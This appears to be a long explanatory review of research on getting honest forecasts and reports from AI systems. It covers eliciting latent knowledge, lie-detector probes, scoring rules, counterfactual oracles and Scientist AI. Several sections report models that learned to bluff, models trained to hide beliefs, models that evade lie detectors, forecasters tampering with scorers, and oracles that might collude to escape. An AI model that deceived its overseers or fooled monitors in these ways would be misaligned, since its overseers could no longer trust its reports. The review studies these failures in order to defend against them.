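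A change in circumstances alters one or more of the circles. In the example, the station's wind gauge jams and shows no wind from then on. If the developers check answers against another station, a system that knows about the fault should stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it does as well as possible after every such change. But if the graders rely on the jammed gauge and don't know about the fault, "no wind" scores best, even in a gale.

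Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is what the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable and observes enough to settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This suggests that developers could train an agent to be honest by rewarding truthful answers.

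Two proven results count against this hope. The first concerns graders who make *learnable mistakes* during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the grader's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Every robustly capable agent then answers with its best guess about the verdict, as in the example of the cracks under fresh paint.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, applies even if the graders make no mistakes during training. It assumes that they would make a mistake in some situation outside training, and that training could produce any agent that performs as well as possible during training. An agent whose goal is always to agree with the grader meets this condition, because agreeing with a grader who makes no mistakes means giving true answers. Training could therefore produce this agent, which would give a wrong answer in any situation where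 the grader would.

Most of the theorem's conclusion is already contained in its assumption about what training could produce. Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A method is not indifferent in this sense if its developers have good evidence that it favours honest reporters. The paper's title therefore overstates the theorem. Even the abstract omits the indifference condition when it says that no training based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty.

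The theorem shows that good scores alone cannot guarantee honesty, even if the scores are perfect and the graders were right every time. It does not give a probability that training will go wrong, so training could still usually produce honest reporters. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues recommend for future research.

Friedl and colleagues also make the generous assumptions that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This excludes the case where a system has no concept that matches "diamond", which would probably make the problem harder. The results about truthful agents and learnable mistakes also require that an answer affects nothing except the score, so they don't cover performative predictions. The impossibility theorem doesn't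 need that condition. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, including the proposed Scientist AI, whose designers have a reply about latent statements.

### Forecasts that come due and questions nobody checks

Nobody can observe in April whether the bridge will reopen by 1 June, but in June the company can check and score the forecast accordingly. If its record were right in every possible situation, predicting the record and predicting the bridge would be the same goal, and the theorem would not apply. Real records are sometimes wrong, so strictly speaking the theorem applies, and the company can't be certain whether its system has learned to forecast the bridge or the road-closures page. If the page is wrong about one bridge in 200, the difference between these goals doesn't matter for the other 199, and drivers will soon notice the error. The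 difference matters much more if the system can cause such errors.

A forecast about 2060 can also be checked eventually, but too late to use the outcome in training now. If the company asks experts to grade the forecast in the meantime, the system may learn to predict the experts' judgments. It might instead apply good habits it learned from forecasts that could be checked sooner, and the theorem doesn't show which is more likely.

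The company has much less evidence for judging a forecast when nobody ever checks the answer. A system might have an excellent record on 10,000 forecasts that came due, but a grader-simulator could have earned the same record by predicting what the graders would see. The unchecked questions include some whose answers would expose a dishonest forecaster, such as whether she damaged the bearing or whether plan A would really have failed.

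How the company rewards unchecked answers also matters. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models and rewarded one kind of claim without verifying it. In one task, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If the model says the function has a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks this. If the model says the function is correct, it receives a reward b without any check, even when there is a bug.

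Suppose a confirmed bug report earns a reward of r, and the model's reports succeed with probability p. On a function with a bug, an honest attempt earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. As a first approximation, the model should remain honest if pr is greater than b. One model's reports succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, so the reward for a confirmed report had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

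Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven set-ups, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run with a ratio above 1, the model ended up honest in more than 20 per cent of the cases where it could have bluffed. Below 1, some models recovered because practice made their checked answers more accurate. For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so the model gained nothing by improving. All nine of those runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed into bluffing, while five of the nine matching runs with a real check ended at least 60 per cent honest.

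Giving a larger reward for bug reports can also make a system worse at recognising correct code. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct functions, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training. The method also works only if the company can check one of the two answers. If it can check neither a claim that the bearing was sound nor a claim that it was cracked, changing the rewards only changes which claim the system tends to make.

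### Reading beliefs from inside a model

If a model's beliefs show up in its internal activity, a developer could look for them there instead of relying on its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* was an early extension of the 2021 work to language models. A common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

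Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before training and then applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff about logic puzzles. They measured the probe's AUROC, which is how often it scored a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so the models still distinguished true cases from false ones internally while giving false answers. But training had also shifted the probe's scores. With its original cutoff, the probe classed between 55 and 98 per cent of the false cases as true, just as the models did. A developer would need some cases with known answers to correct the cutoff.

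Probes can have the same ambiguity as the vault's reporter. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally whether a secret value is 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. After training, the main model lied to rivals in every test. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

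With allies, the true answer and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so we can't tell from the ally data which one the probe has learned to read. The first result therefore doesn't establish that the model had stopped representing the truth. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes were both perfect with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

To fit a probe on both kinds of conversation, graders must know the truth in cases where the model lies, and they don't know it when the question is about a latent variable. They might fit the probe on lies they can check and hope that it works on others. Jayabahu's game is too simple to show whether it would, because the prompt states the secret value and the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

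In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors in a more realistic setting. They first gave 31 models prompts that led the models to lie about facts they knew. Four kinds of detector all worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide particular beliefs or behaviours, such as a belief about whether the user is male or female. Each model's written reasoning showed what it was hiding, but its final answer denied it.

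The table gives each detector's median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the proportion of lies it catches and the proportion of honest answers it labels as honest. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Lies prompted by instructions | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
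| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The cutoff was again part of the problem, since both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models. Another AI system that read the models' written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage it might not have elsewhere.

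Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known earlier result. A probe that had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones, in fact caught 73.2 per cent. If 100 answers in 100,000 were lies, such a probe would flag about 73 of them along with 999 honest answers, so about 7 per cent of its warnings would be correct. They consider it plausible that such warnings could still help an investigator decide where to look, but conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

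Investigators may do better by changing how they question a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), auditors tried to extract secrets from models trained to keep them. Examining the models' internals worked better than ordinary questioning. Writing the first words of a model's reply for it, or having it write the user's side of the conversation, worked better still and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the settings.

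A developer could go further and reward a model for passing a lie detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a detector on a small set of answers with known labels and used it to help grade the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. If the detector catches a proportion t of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which is less than 1 once t exceeds a third. Telling the truth then scores higher on average than lying indiscriminately, but a lie that the detector misses still scores highest.

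The results depended on the training method. Models that generated their own answers and could try out new ones sometimes ended up deceptive more than 85 per cent of the time while evading the detector. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models that learned only from a fixed set of answers were deceptive less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detection rates. So training with a detector can work, at least for models with up to 8 billion parameters and lies that the surrounding text directly contradicts.

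A more cautious developer would leave the detector out of training and use it only to audit the finished model. This removes the direct reward for fooling the detector. But if the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, the audit becomes a target too. If every model is deceptive and the detector has an independent 27 per cent chance of missing each one, a model would pass by about the fourth attempt on average.

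## The case for changing how forecasts are scored

The forecaster who damages the bearing and the adviser who lies about plan A are both doing what their pay rewards. One could therefore try to change the payment rule instead of the forecasters, and economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do so. The proposals mostly cover questions whose answers somebody will eventually learn, and each depends on assumptions about what the forecaster can do or what the principal knows.

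### Paying more when things go well

A prediction market, in which people trade on what will happen, can reward harmful acts. Shi, Conitzer and Guo give two examples in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009). A market on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody a reason to take actions that are bad for the principal, and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

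For the bridge, one such rule (a simple illustration, not taken from their paper) adds a bonus of 1 to the forecaster's pay if the bridge reopens:

pay = y − (q − y)²

The bonus doesn't depend on her report q, so she still does best by reporting honestly, as long as the report has no effect on the bridge. Whatever she reported, she earns 2q more if the bridge reopens than if it stays shut, so she never gains by keeping it shut. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, because someone who had reported 0.1 would still earn more if the bridge stayed shut.

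An honest forecaster's expected score is now p². If she damages the bearing, p falls from 0.7 to 0.02 and her expected score falls from 0.49 to almost zero. Chasing up the late permit instead raises p to 0.95 and her expected score to 0.90. Under Brier loss alone, she had no reason to prefer chasing up the permit to damaging the bearing.

The company has to say which outcome it prefers, and the rule protects only what that outcome describes, so she could also earn the bonus by pressing the engineers to open an unsafe bridge. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

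The rule can also be expensive. An ordinary market can pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total payment doesn't grow with the number of forecasters. But if any of 100 employees might reach the bridge, each needs a stake in its reopening. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay roughly n times as much as one without this property.

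The bonus also gives the forecaster a reason to report less honestly if the forecast affects the event. In the earlier example with p = 0.6 and an influence α of 0.3, she reported 0.675 under Brier loss alone. With the bonus, she reports 1 and the probability becomes 0.72. The company is more likely to get its bridge, but the forecast is 28 percentage points too high.

Some forecasters have a stake in the decision apart from any payment for their forecast, such as an adviser whose brother owns a business it would affect. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes a compensating payment that, combined with the expert's private gain from the decision, forms a proper scoring rule. In the basic version, the expert has to know how the decision-maker turns forecasts into decisions, and the decision-maker has to know what each decision is worth to the expert.

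A principal can also create such a stake by accident. Suppose a company lets an AI system act only if the system reports at least 0.8 confidence of success, and the system values permission as much as a 0.01 improvement in its Brier score. If its actual confidence is p, exaggerating to 0.8 worsens its expected score by (0.8 − p)², so it will exaggerate whenever p is between 0.7 and 0.8. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* describes such a report as rewarded twice, once for accuracy and once for what it authorises. It shows that a principal who sets the right threshold can still select exactly as if the reports were truthful. In this example that threshold is 0.9, because only systems with a p of at least 0.8 will gain enough from permission to report 0.9. The company would make the right decisions, but it would have to know how much the system valued permission, and it couldn't take a report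 of 0.9 literally.

### Auditing the forecaster

The bonus leaves the forecaster with a financial stake in what happens to the bridge. Basing her pay on an audit of whether she told the truth could remove that stake.

Chan supposes that an audit is more likely to catch a forecaster the further her report r is from p, the probability the event would have had without her forecast. If her expected fine is c(r − p)² and the company also charges her Brier loss, her best report is

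r = p + α(2p − 1) / (2c + 2 − 4α).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.3, a fine with c = 1 lowers her report from 0.675 to 0.621, and one with c = 10 lowers it to 0.603, but it never reaches 0.6, however large c is.

Chan proposes that the company stop scoring the forecaster against the outcome. It pays her a fixed fee k and keeps the audit, so her expected pay is k − c(r − p)². This is highest when r = p, however much she can influence the event, and she gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

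But the auditor has to find out what p was. Chan acknowledges that the rule therefore assumes knowledge of p, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. A company that could always calculate p wouldn't need a forecaster, though it could still make sense to check one forecast in 20 at great expense and impose a large fine for failing. Or the auditor could look for evidence of what the forecaster believed, as an investigator might subpoena a bank's documents. The forecaster would then have no reason to learn anything, since she could pass by reporting her beliefs even if she were ignorant.

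Chan doubts that the idea applies to algorithms, because it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit cost on one. Developers could build the fine into training, but the auditor would then need to read the system's beliefs, and the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested were unreliable on lies that models had learned in training.

The audit can also reward an inaccurate forecast. In Chan's election example, it rewards a forecast of 0.9, the candidate's chance of winning without a forecast. Once voters have read that forecast, the chance falls to about 0.64. The audit would penalize the forecaster for reporting the fixed point of about 0.78, which would still be accurate after voters had read it.

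Boeken and colleagues avoid this by comparing forecasts with what happens after people have read them. Suppose the forecaster gives the same probability f for n similar bridges and a fraction p̂ of them reopen. The company charges her

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1).

The first term measures how far the forecast was from the observed frequency. The second subtracts the average amount that luck adds to that gap, so the expected penalty is the squared difference between f and the real probability. If subcontractors read the forecasts, her expected penalty is now about 0.003 for reporting 0.675 and zero for reporting an honest 0.6. She also gains nothing by damaging bearings, because an honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.02.

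This can also remove the reward for learning. The forecaster who read the engineer's report lowered her expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.17. Here her expected loss would be zero whether she read the reports or ignored them and said 0.7 for every bridge. The company could restore the reward by sorting the bridges by inspection result and scoring each group separately, since saying 0.7 for both groups would then give a loss of 0.04. But to sort them, it would already need the information it hoped to get from the forecaster.

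### Scoring only the answers nobody sees

If the problem is that people react to forecasts, one could score only the forecasts nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call a system scored this way a *counterfactual oracle* in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.

Someone asks the oracle a question, and it answers before a random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer. With a small probability, the draw triggers an *erasure*, in which an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

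The oracle can therefore score points only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer can't influence anyone. So its best answer is the probability of the event given that the answer is erased. The oracle gains nothing by persuading people to close the bridge or release it from its restrictions. The answers people do read are still useful, because the oracle has to choose each answer before it can know whether that answer will be erased.

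Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people did see it, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from predictions that nobody saw, and its error went to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network correctly learned to predict 6. Publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

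It is sometimes more useful to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A warning that a pier will fail without repairs is useful even though someone then repairs it. But a haulage company planning its deliveries would rather know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast.

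The guarantee holds only if the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated and the question is precise enough for the scorer to settle on its own. After an erasure, someone must also carry out whatever the question was about. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must test the treatment when the answer is hidden, or nothing rewards the oracle for a useful answer.

The design also requires that no one ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes also warn that the design's safety depends on how several oracles interact. If two newspapers hide answers at independent random times, then when one newspaper's forecast is missing, its readers will usually have seen the other's. Each oracle then learns from a world that the other has influenced, and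 two similar oracles could make self-fulfilling predictions together. The newspapers could prevent this by sharing one random draw, if they knew about each other and agreed to it.

Rare events are a problem because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If one answer in 100 is hidden, 10,000 questions about banks produce about 100 scored answers. If one bank in 200 suffers a run, those 100 answers will probably not include any runs. The newspaper could hide more answers, but its readers would lose more of the forecasts they wanted.

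Hiding a forecast also doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. If subcontractors moved to the city because last year's forecasts were optimistic, their presence still affects the outcome that this year's hidden forecast predicts. A ten-year forecast would have to stay hidden for ten years, and nobody could ask the question again during that time. And if readers are used to a daily forecast, its absence may alarm them, so the oracle would be predicting how they react to not having one.

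*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning. The owners then always get an answer, but they depend on the system's model of a world in which nobody reads the answer.

The discussion *oracle paper*, on the forum LessWrong, raises the more speculative objection that one released oracle might release all the others. Similar oracles might therefore favour answers that help any of them escape, even though no oracle gains directly from its own published answer. This would require a far more capable system than one that forecasts bridges.

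### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Another approach is to ask questions whose answers the forecast can't affect. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast for these patients can be right, because any forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The system minimises its expected Brier loss by forecasting exactly 70 per cent, the highest forecast that still denies the patient extra care.

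The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one with the care and one without, and both can be right. In Boeken and colleagues' more general version, the forecaster states the probability of an outcome given another variable, chosen so that the forecast can affect the outcome only through that variable. For the bridge, that variable might be the number of crews. The chance of reopening could be 0.5 with 10 crews and 0.8 with 20, however many crews the forecast attracts. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures under different emissions scenarios.

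Boeken and colleagues prove that when the principal knows only which things affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the chosen variable blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. They admit that this condition may be hard to justify in practice. For example, a forecast might persuade the city to extend the crews' working hours as well as change the number of crews, and the forecaster would then have to allow for both.

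Even when a question has a correct answer, a system may have no reason to report it. The hospital's system would score best by saying truthfully that the risk is 90 per cent without care and falsely that it is even higher with care, which is the same kind of lie the adviser told about plan A.

One repair is to pay the adviser mainly for results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. Boeken and colleagues build on their work by proposing to pay the adviser the principal's utility from the outcome, plus a smaller payment for accuracy. If the accuracy payment is smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two plans, the adviser does best by getting the right plan chosen and then forecasting its outcome honestly.

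Plan A succeeds with probability 0.7 and plan B with probability 0.05. Suppose the company pays the adviser 1 for a successful delivery plus 0.6 × (1 − Brier loss). If she is honest, she expects to earn 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.79 = 1.17. If she talks the company into plan B, she expects to earn 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9525 = 0.62.

This works well for one transformer, but the company has to put a value on every outcome and know in advance how much its options differ. Hudson adds that paying for results can fail if an outcome changes what the principal wants or is able to report. An adviser paid according to how satisfied her client says he is could manipulate the client instead of improving the plan.

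Another repair is to choose at random, which avoids having to specify values. Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the company would usually take the better-looking plan but occasionally take the other, then divide the adviser's loss by the probability it had assigned to choosing that plan. If it takes the worse-looking plan 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies her loss by 100 when it does. Her expected loss is then the sum of her losses on both plans, whichever one she makes look better. It is 0.26 if she is honest and 0.73 if she lies about plan A.

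But the company must sometimes put its transformer on the barge. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking really bad actions at random. In machine learning, training requires more data the rarer those actions are.

### Setting advisers against each other

Under Hudson's remedy, the company asks two advisers for forecasts on both plans. For each plan it accepts the more optimistic forecast, and it then follows the plan with the highest one. It pays each adviser the other's Brier loss on that plan minus her own, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The company doesn't have to choose at random or assign a value to each outcome.

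Suppose both advisers know the true probabilities and both honestly give plan B a 0.05 chance. Their pay then depends on what they say about plan A:

| First adviser on plan A | Second adviser on plan A | Plan taken | First adviser's expected pay | Second adviser's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | A | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | B | 0 | 0 |

An adviser working alone gained 0.1625 by steering the company to plan B. Here the rival's honest forecast keeps the company on plan A, and the liar's error lowers her score. If both lie, the company takes plan B, which is easier to predict, but neither gains because this reduces both advisers' losses equally. Either could then gain 0.48 by telling the truth about plan A.

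Overstating the barge's chances doesn't work either. An adviser who gives plan B a 0.9 chance of success gets it chosen, but she then expects to lose 0.72 to her honest rival.

Hudson proves that with two or more advisers who know the true probabilities, the company takes its best option in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other options can still be wrong, but only somewhat, because an adviser who lies too drastically about one gives her rival a reason to get that option chosen and profit from the error. To get honest forecasts for more options, the company can randomise a little among only the options it is willing to take, so the transformer never has to go on the barge.

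The company may find it hard to ignore the gloomier forecast when its advisers disagree. Averaging the forecasts also works with two advisers, but with three or more, one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh the rest. An earlier version of Hudson's paper proposes fixing this by occasionally leaving out one adviser at random.

The advisers' shared knowledge is the weakest assumption. Suppose both know that plan A has a 0.5 chance of success. A new plan C has a 0.3 chance, but only the first adviser knows this, and the second thinks it has a 0.6 chance. If the company believes the more hopeful adviser, it takes plan C because of the second adviser's mistake. If it averages honest forecasts, plan C gets 0.45 and the company correctly takes plan A. But the first adviser can stop this by giving plan A a 0.39 chance, which lowers its average to 0.445. The company then takes plan C, and she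 expects to earn (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 from her rival's ignorance. Nobody ever tests what she said about plan A. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from Hudson's paper.)

Hudson thinks this matters less when both advisers are parts of the same model, and tested the idea in the simulation described earlier. In one version of the test, the model trained against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, it made two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called *dropout*. The model became more accurate across all eight actions in both versions.

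A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the principal. Training with dropout removed the steering faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it. Hudson speculates that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster a reason to get the disputed action chosen. The results held with Brier loss and with more than two advisers. But two versions of one network probably disagree much less than an adviser who has inspected the bridge and one who hasn't.

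The two advisers have little reason to collude, because their pay always adds up to zero and they have no joint profit to share. With three advisers, two could agree to exploit the third. If the company also renews contracts based on each adviser's average Brier loss, both advisers again benefit from predictable plans, and the agreement to recommend the barge becomes worth keeping. To be safe, the company would have to make every reward relative, including the informal ones.

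Zero-sum rewards also do nothing about advisers that want something other than the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider oracles that want to escape and can send only five-bit messages, which are too short to be dangerous. If two oracles each answer half of the same question, they could together send any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend scoring and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second.

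### What sabotage and tampering would earn

Most of these remedies deal with the influence a forecaster has through the forecast itself. A forecaster with access to the bridge or the road-closures page could also tamper with either one directly. The table shows how much this would add to her expected pay under four of the rules, compared with an honest forecast of 0.7. In the third row, her rival also forecasts 0.7 and doesn't know what she has done.

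| Payment rule | Reading the engineer's report | Damaging the bearing | Controlling the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss alone | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Brier loss and a bonus of 1 for reopening | 0.04 | −0.49 | 0.51 |
| Brier loss compared with a rival's | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Flat fee and an audit of her beliefs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She would get the same score by misleading the engineers as by damaging the bearing. Misleading the clerk who rules on the outcome would likewise raise her score as much as editing the page.

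The bonus gives her a strong reason not to sabotage the bridge, but it more than doubles the reward for a false record, because she now wants the page both to show an open bridge and to match her forecast. Paying the adviser for successful deliveries has the same weakness if someone can falsify a delivery note. Competition more than doubles the rewards for both sabotage and tampering, since a rival who doesn't know about them makes a large error. A rival who suspects tampering has a reason to expose it, though Hudson's proofs don't cover this. The rival could also respond by tampering.

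Under the flat fee, the road-closures page no longer affects the forecaster's pay, but the auditor's findings determine whether she is fined. Chan doesn't discuss how to protect the audit. The counterfactual oracle still earns an ordinary score when its answer is hidden, so on those occasions it would gain as much from controlling the scorer as it would from controlling the page under Brier loss alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the scorer is secure and that the oracle can act only through its answers. A company that used the design would have to ensure both by other means.

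## The case for training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Payment rules matter only to a forecaster who wants to be paid. Human forecasters do, but a machine-learning system has only the tendencies its training gave it. Training for accuracy might produce a system that tries to make its predictions come true, or one that outputs whatever number best fits its data and has no preference about what happens next. Some researchers think developers can reliably get the second kind if they are careful about what training rewards.

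### A predictor that does not recognise itself

John Maxwell (2019) replied to Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He argued that such a machine would probably be a "dualist", meaning that it would treat data about itself like any other data. Its picture of the world might include a box called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but nothing in that picture would identify the box as the machine itself.

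Maxwell considers what happens when a forecast depends on the machine's own next forecast. To predict that next forecast, the machine has to simulate itself, and the simulated machine has to simulate another, and so on. Either the calculation never ends or the machine uses a rough description instead, such as that its forecasts are usually right. In both cases, the machine doesn't have its answer while it is still computing it.

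A plain predictor would need an extra step to make a self-fulfilling forecast on purpose. Maxwell compares this to a stock analyst who is about to write that a share will stay overpriced. She realises that her column will make investors sell, so she looks for a column that will still be true after they have read it. A plain predictor doesn't take this step unless somebody builds it in or training produces it.

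Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied to Maxwell that training could well produce the self-recognition Maxwell thought was missing, because training tends to favour simple models. A model that has a lot of information about itself but doesn't recognise itself has to store that information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its representation of the world. Using one copy for both is simpler, and would amount to self-recognition. Maxwell answered that a compression program is no better at compressing its own source code than any other file. Neither had experimental evidence, and they did not reach agreement.

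Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noticed that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell meant *offline* training, in which the machine learns from a fixed list of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden meant *online* training, in which it makes a forecast, waits for the outcome and learns from it. Finnveden accepted that offline training would probably produce a dualist. Maxwell said that online training sounded more like reinforcement learning, which he had not meant. Finnveden then warned that a developer might train online without noticing the difference, since in both cases a program compares forecasts with outcomes.

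### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. The training objective would not depend on interaction with the real world and would have a single best solution. More computing power should then bring the system closer to that solution, whereas it might help an agent find loopholes in its goal.

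*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a partly formal safety argument. The predictor learns from a dataset that stays fixed throughout training. Before a document enters the dataset, software rewrites its contents as direct observations or as claims that somebody made. If a contractor writes on 3 April that the old bearing was sound, the dataset records that the contractor wrote this on 3 April. That record is true even if the bearing was cracked, and the bearing's actual condition is treated as a separate unknown. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the similar example of a company that says its product is safe.

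Keeping claims separate from facts is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people. Suppose half of all old bearings are sound and half are cracked, and contractors describe 95 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the cracked ones as sound. A system that imitated contractors would say "sound" about 88 per cent of the time. But a bearing that a contractor describes as sound has only about a 54 per cent chance of being sound (0.475/0.875).

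That 0.54 is a *posterior*, the probability that Bayes' rule gives after combining prior beliefs with evidence. The predictor's target is the posterior for an enormous set of statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Its prior would favour explanations with shorter descriptions, and its training loss would reach zero only if every answer matched the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest because they are not influenced by their own effects, but the answers can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

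The remaining requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards or selects a candidate predictor for the effects of its deployed answers on the world. It applies to the training loss, model updates, and the choice of which *checkpoint*, or saved version, to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but Lu and Bengio explain that causing a change in the world does not improve its training score.

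Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement as a symmetry. If possible futures are relabelled in a way that changes neither the past nor the prior, such as by swapping heads and tails on a future coin toss, training must treat the original predictor and its relabelled version the same way.

In their example, a point moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast if that is between 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast in this range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the point towards 10 by forecasting a likely step to the right when the point is below 10 and a likely step to the left when it is above. A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this, because it has to pull the point just as hard towards −10.

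The paper acknowledges that the predictor could still steer the point to zero, which is its own mirror image. The predictor could also push the point away from zero on either side by forecasting a 0.75 chance that each step will lead away from zero. This would satisfy the mirror symmetry and reduce the expected Brier loss of each forecast from 0.25 to about 0.19. The symmetry in this example therefore rules out a preference for right over left, but not a preference for predictable steps. To exclude that preference, the designers have to rely on the more direct rule against rewarding consequences.

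### Who decides what to publish

Even a predictor with no stake in outcomes has to forecast events that its forecasts will affect. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. In Chan's election example, the forecast would then give the candidate a 0.9 chance of winning, although her real chance falls to about 0.64 once voters have read it.

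The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an *intervention*, an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. Given any number q, the predictor can estimate how probable the event would be if somebody published q. A separate program, the *scaffold*, uses these estimates to decide what to publish. It looks for a fixed point, a value of q that matches the predictor's estimate of the event's probability if q were published. In the election, the fixed point is about 0.78. The scaffold's choice provides no training signal to the predictor.

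The newspaper that forecasts bank runs has three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. The newspaper would then print 0.1, whereas a system minimising its Brier loss would announce that the bank was certain to fail. Somebody still has to specify which outcomes are better, and oracles were supposed to make that unnecessary. But the specification is in code that people can read and change, which seems better than a preference hidden in a network's weights.

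The criteria need particular care when there is no fixed point, because the scaffold may then publish the forecast that comes closest to matching its own result. In Hudson's hospital, where no forecast of a patient's risk can be right, the closest match is exactly 70 per cent, which is 20 points too low and denies the patient extra care. A system minimising its Brier loss makes the same forecast. A disinterested predictor with a badly chosen publishing rule can therefore do just as much harm, although people would find the cause more easily.

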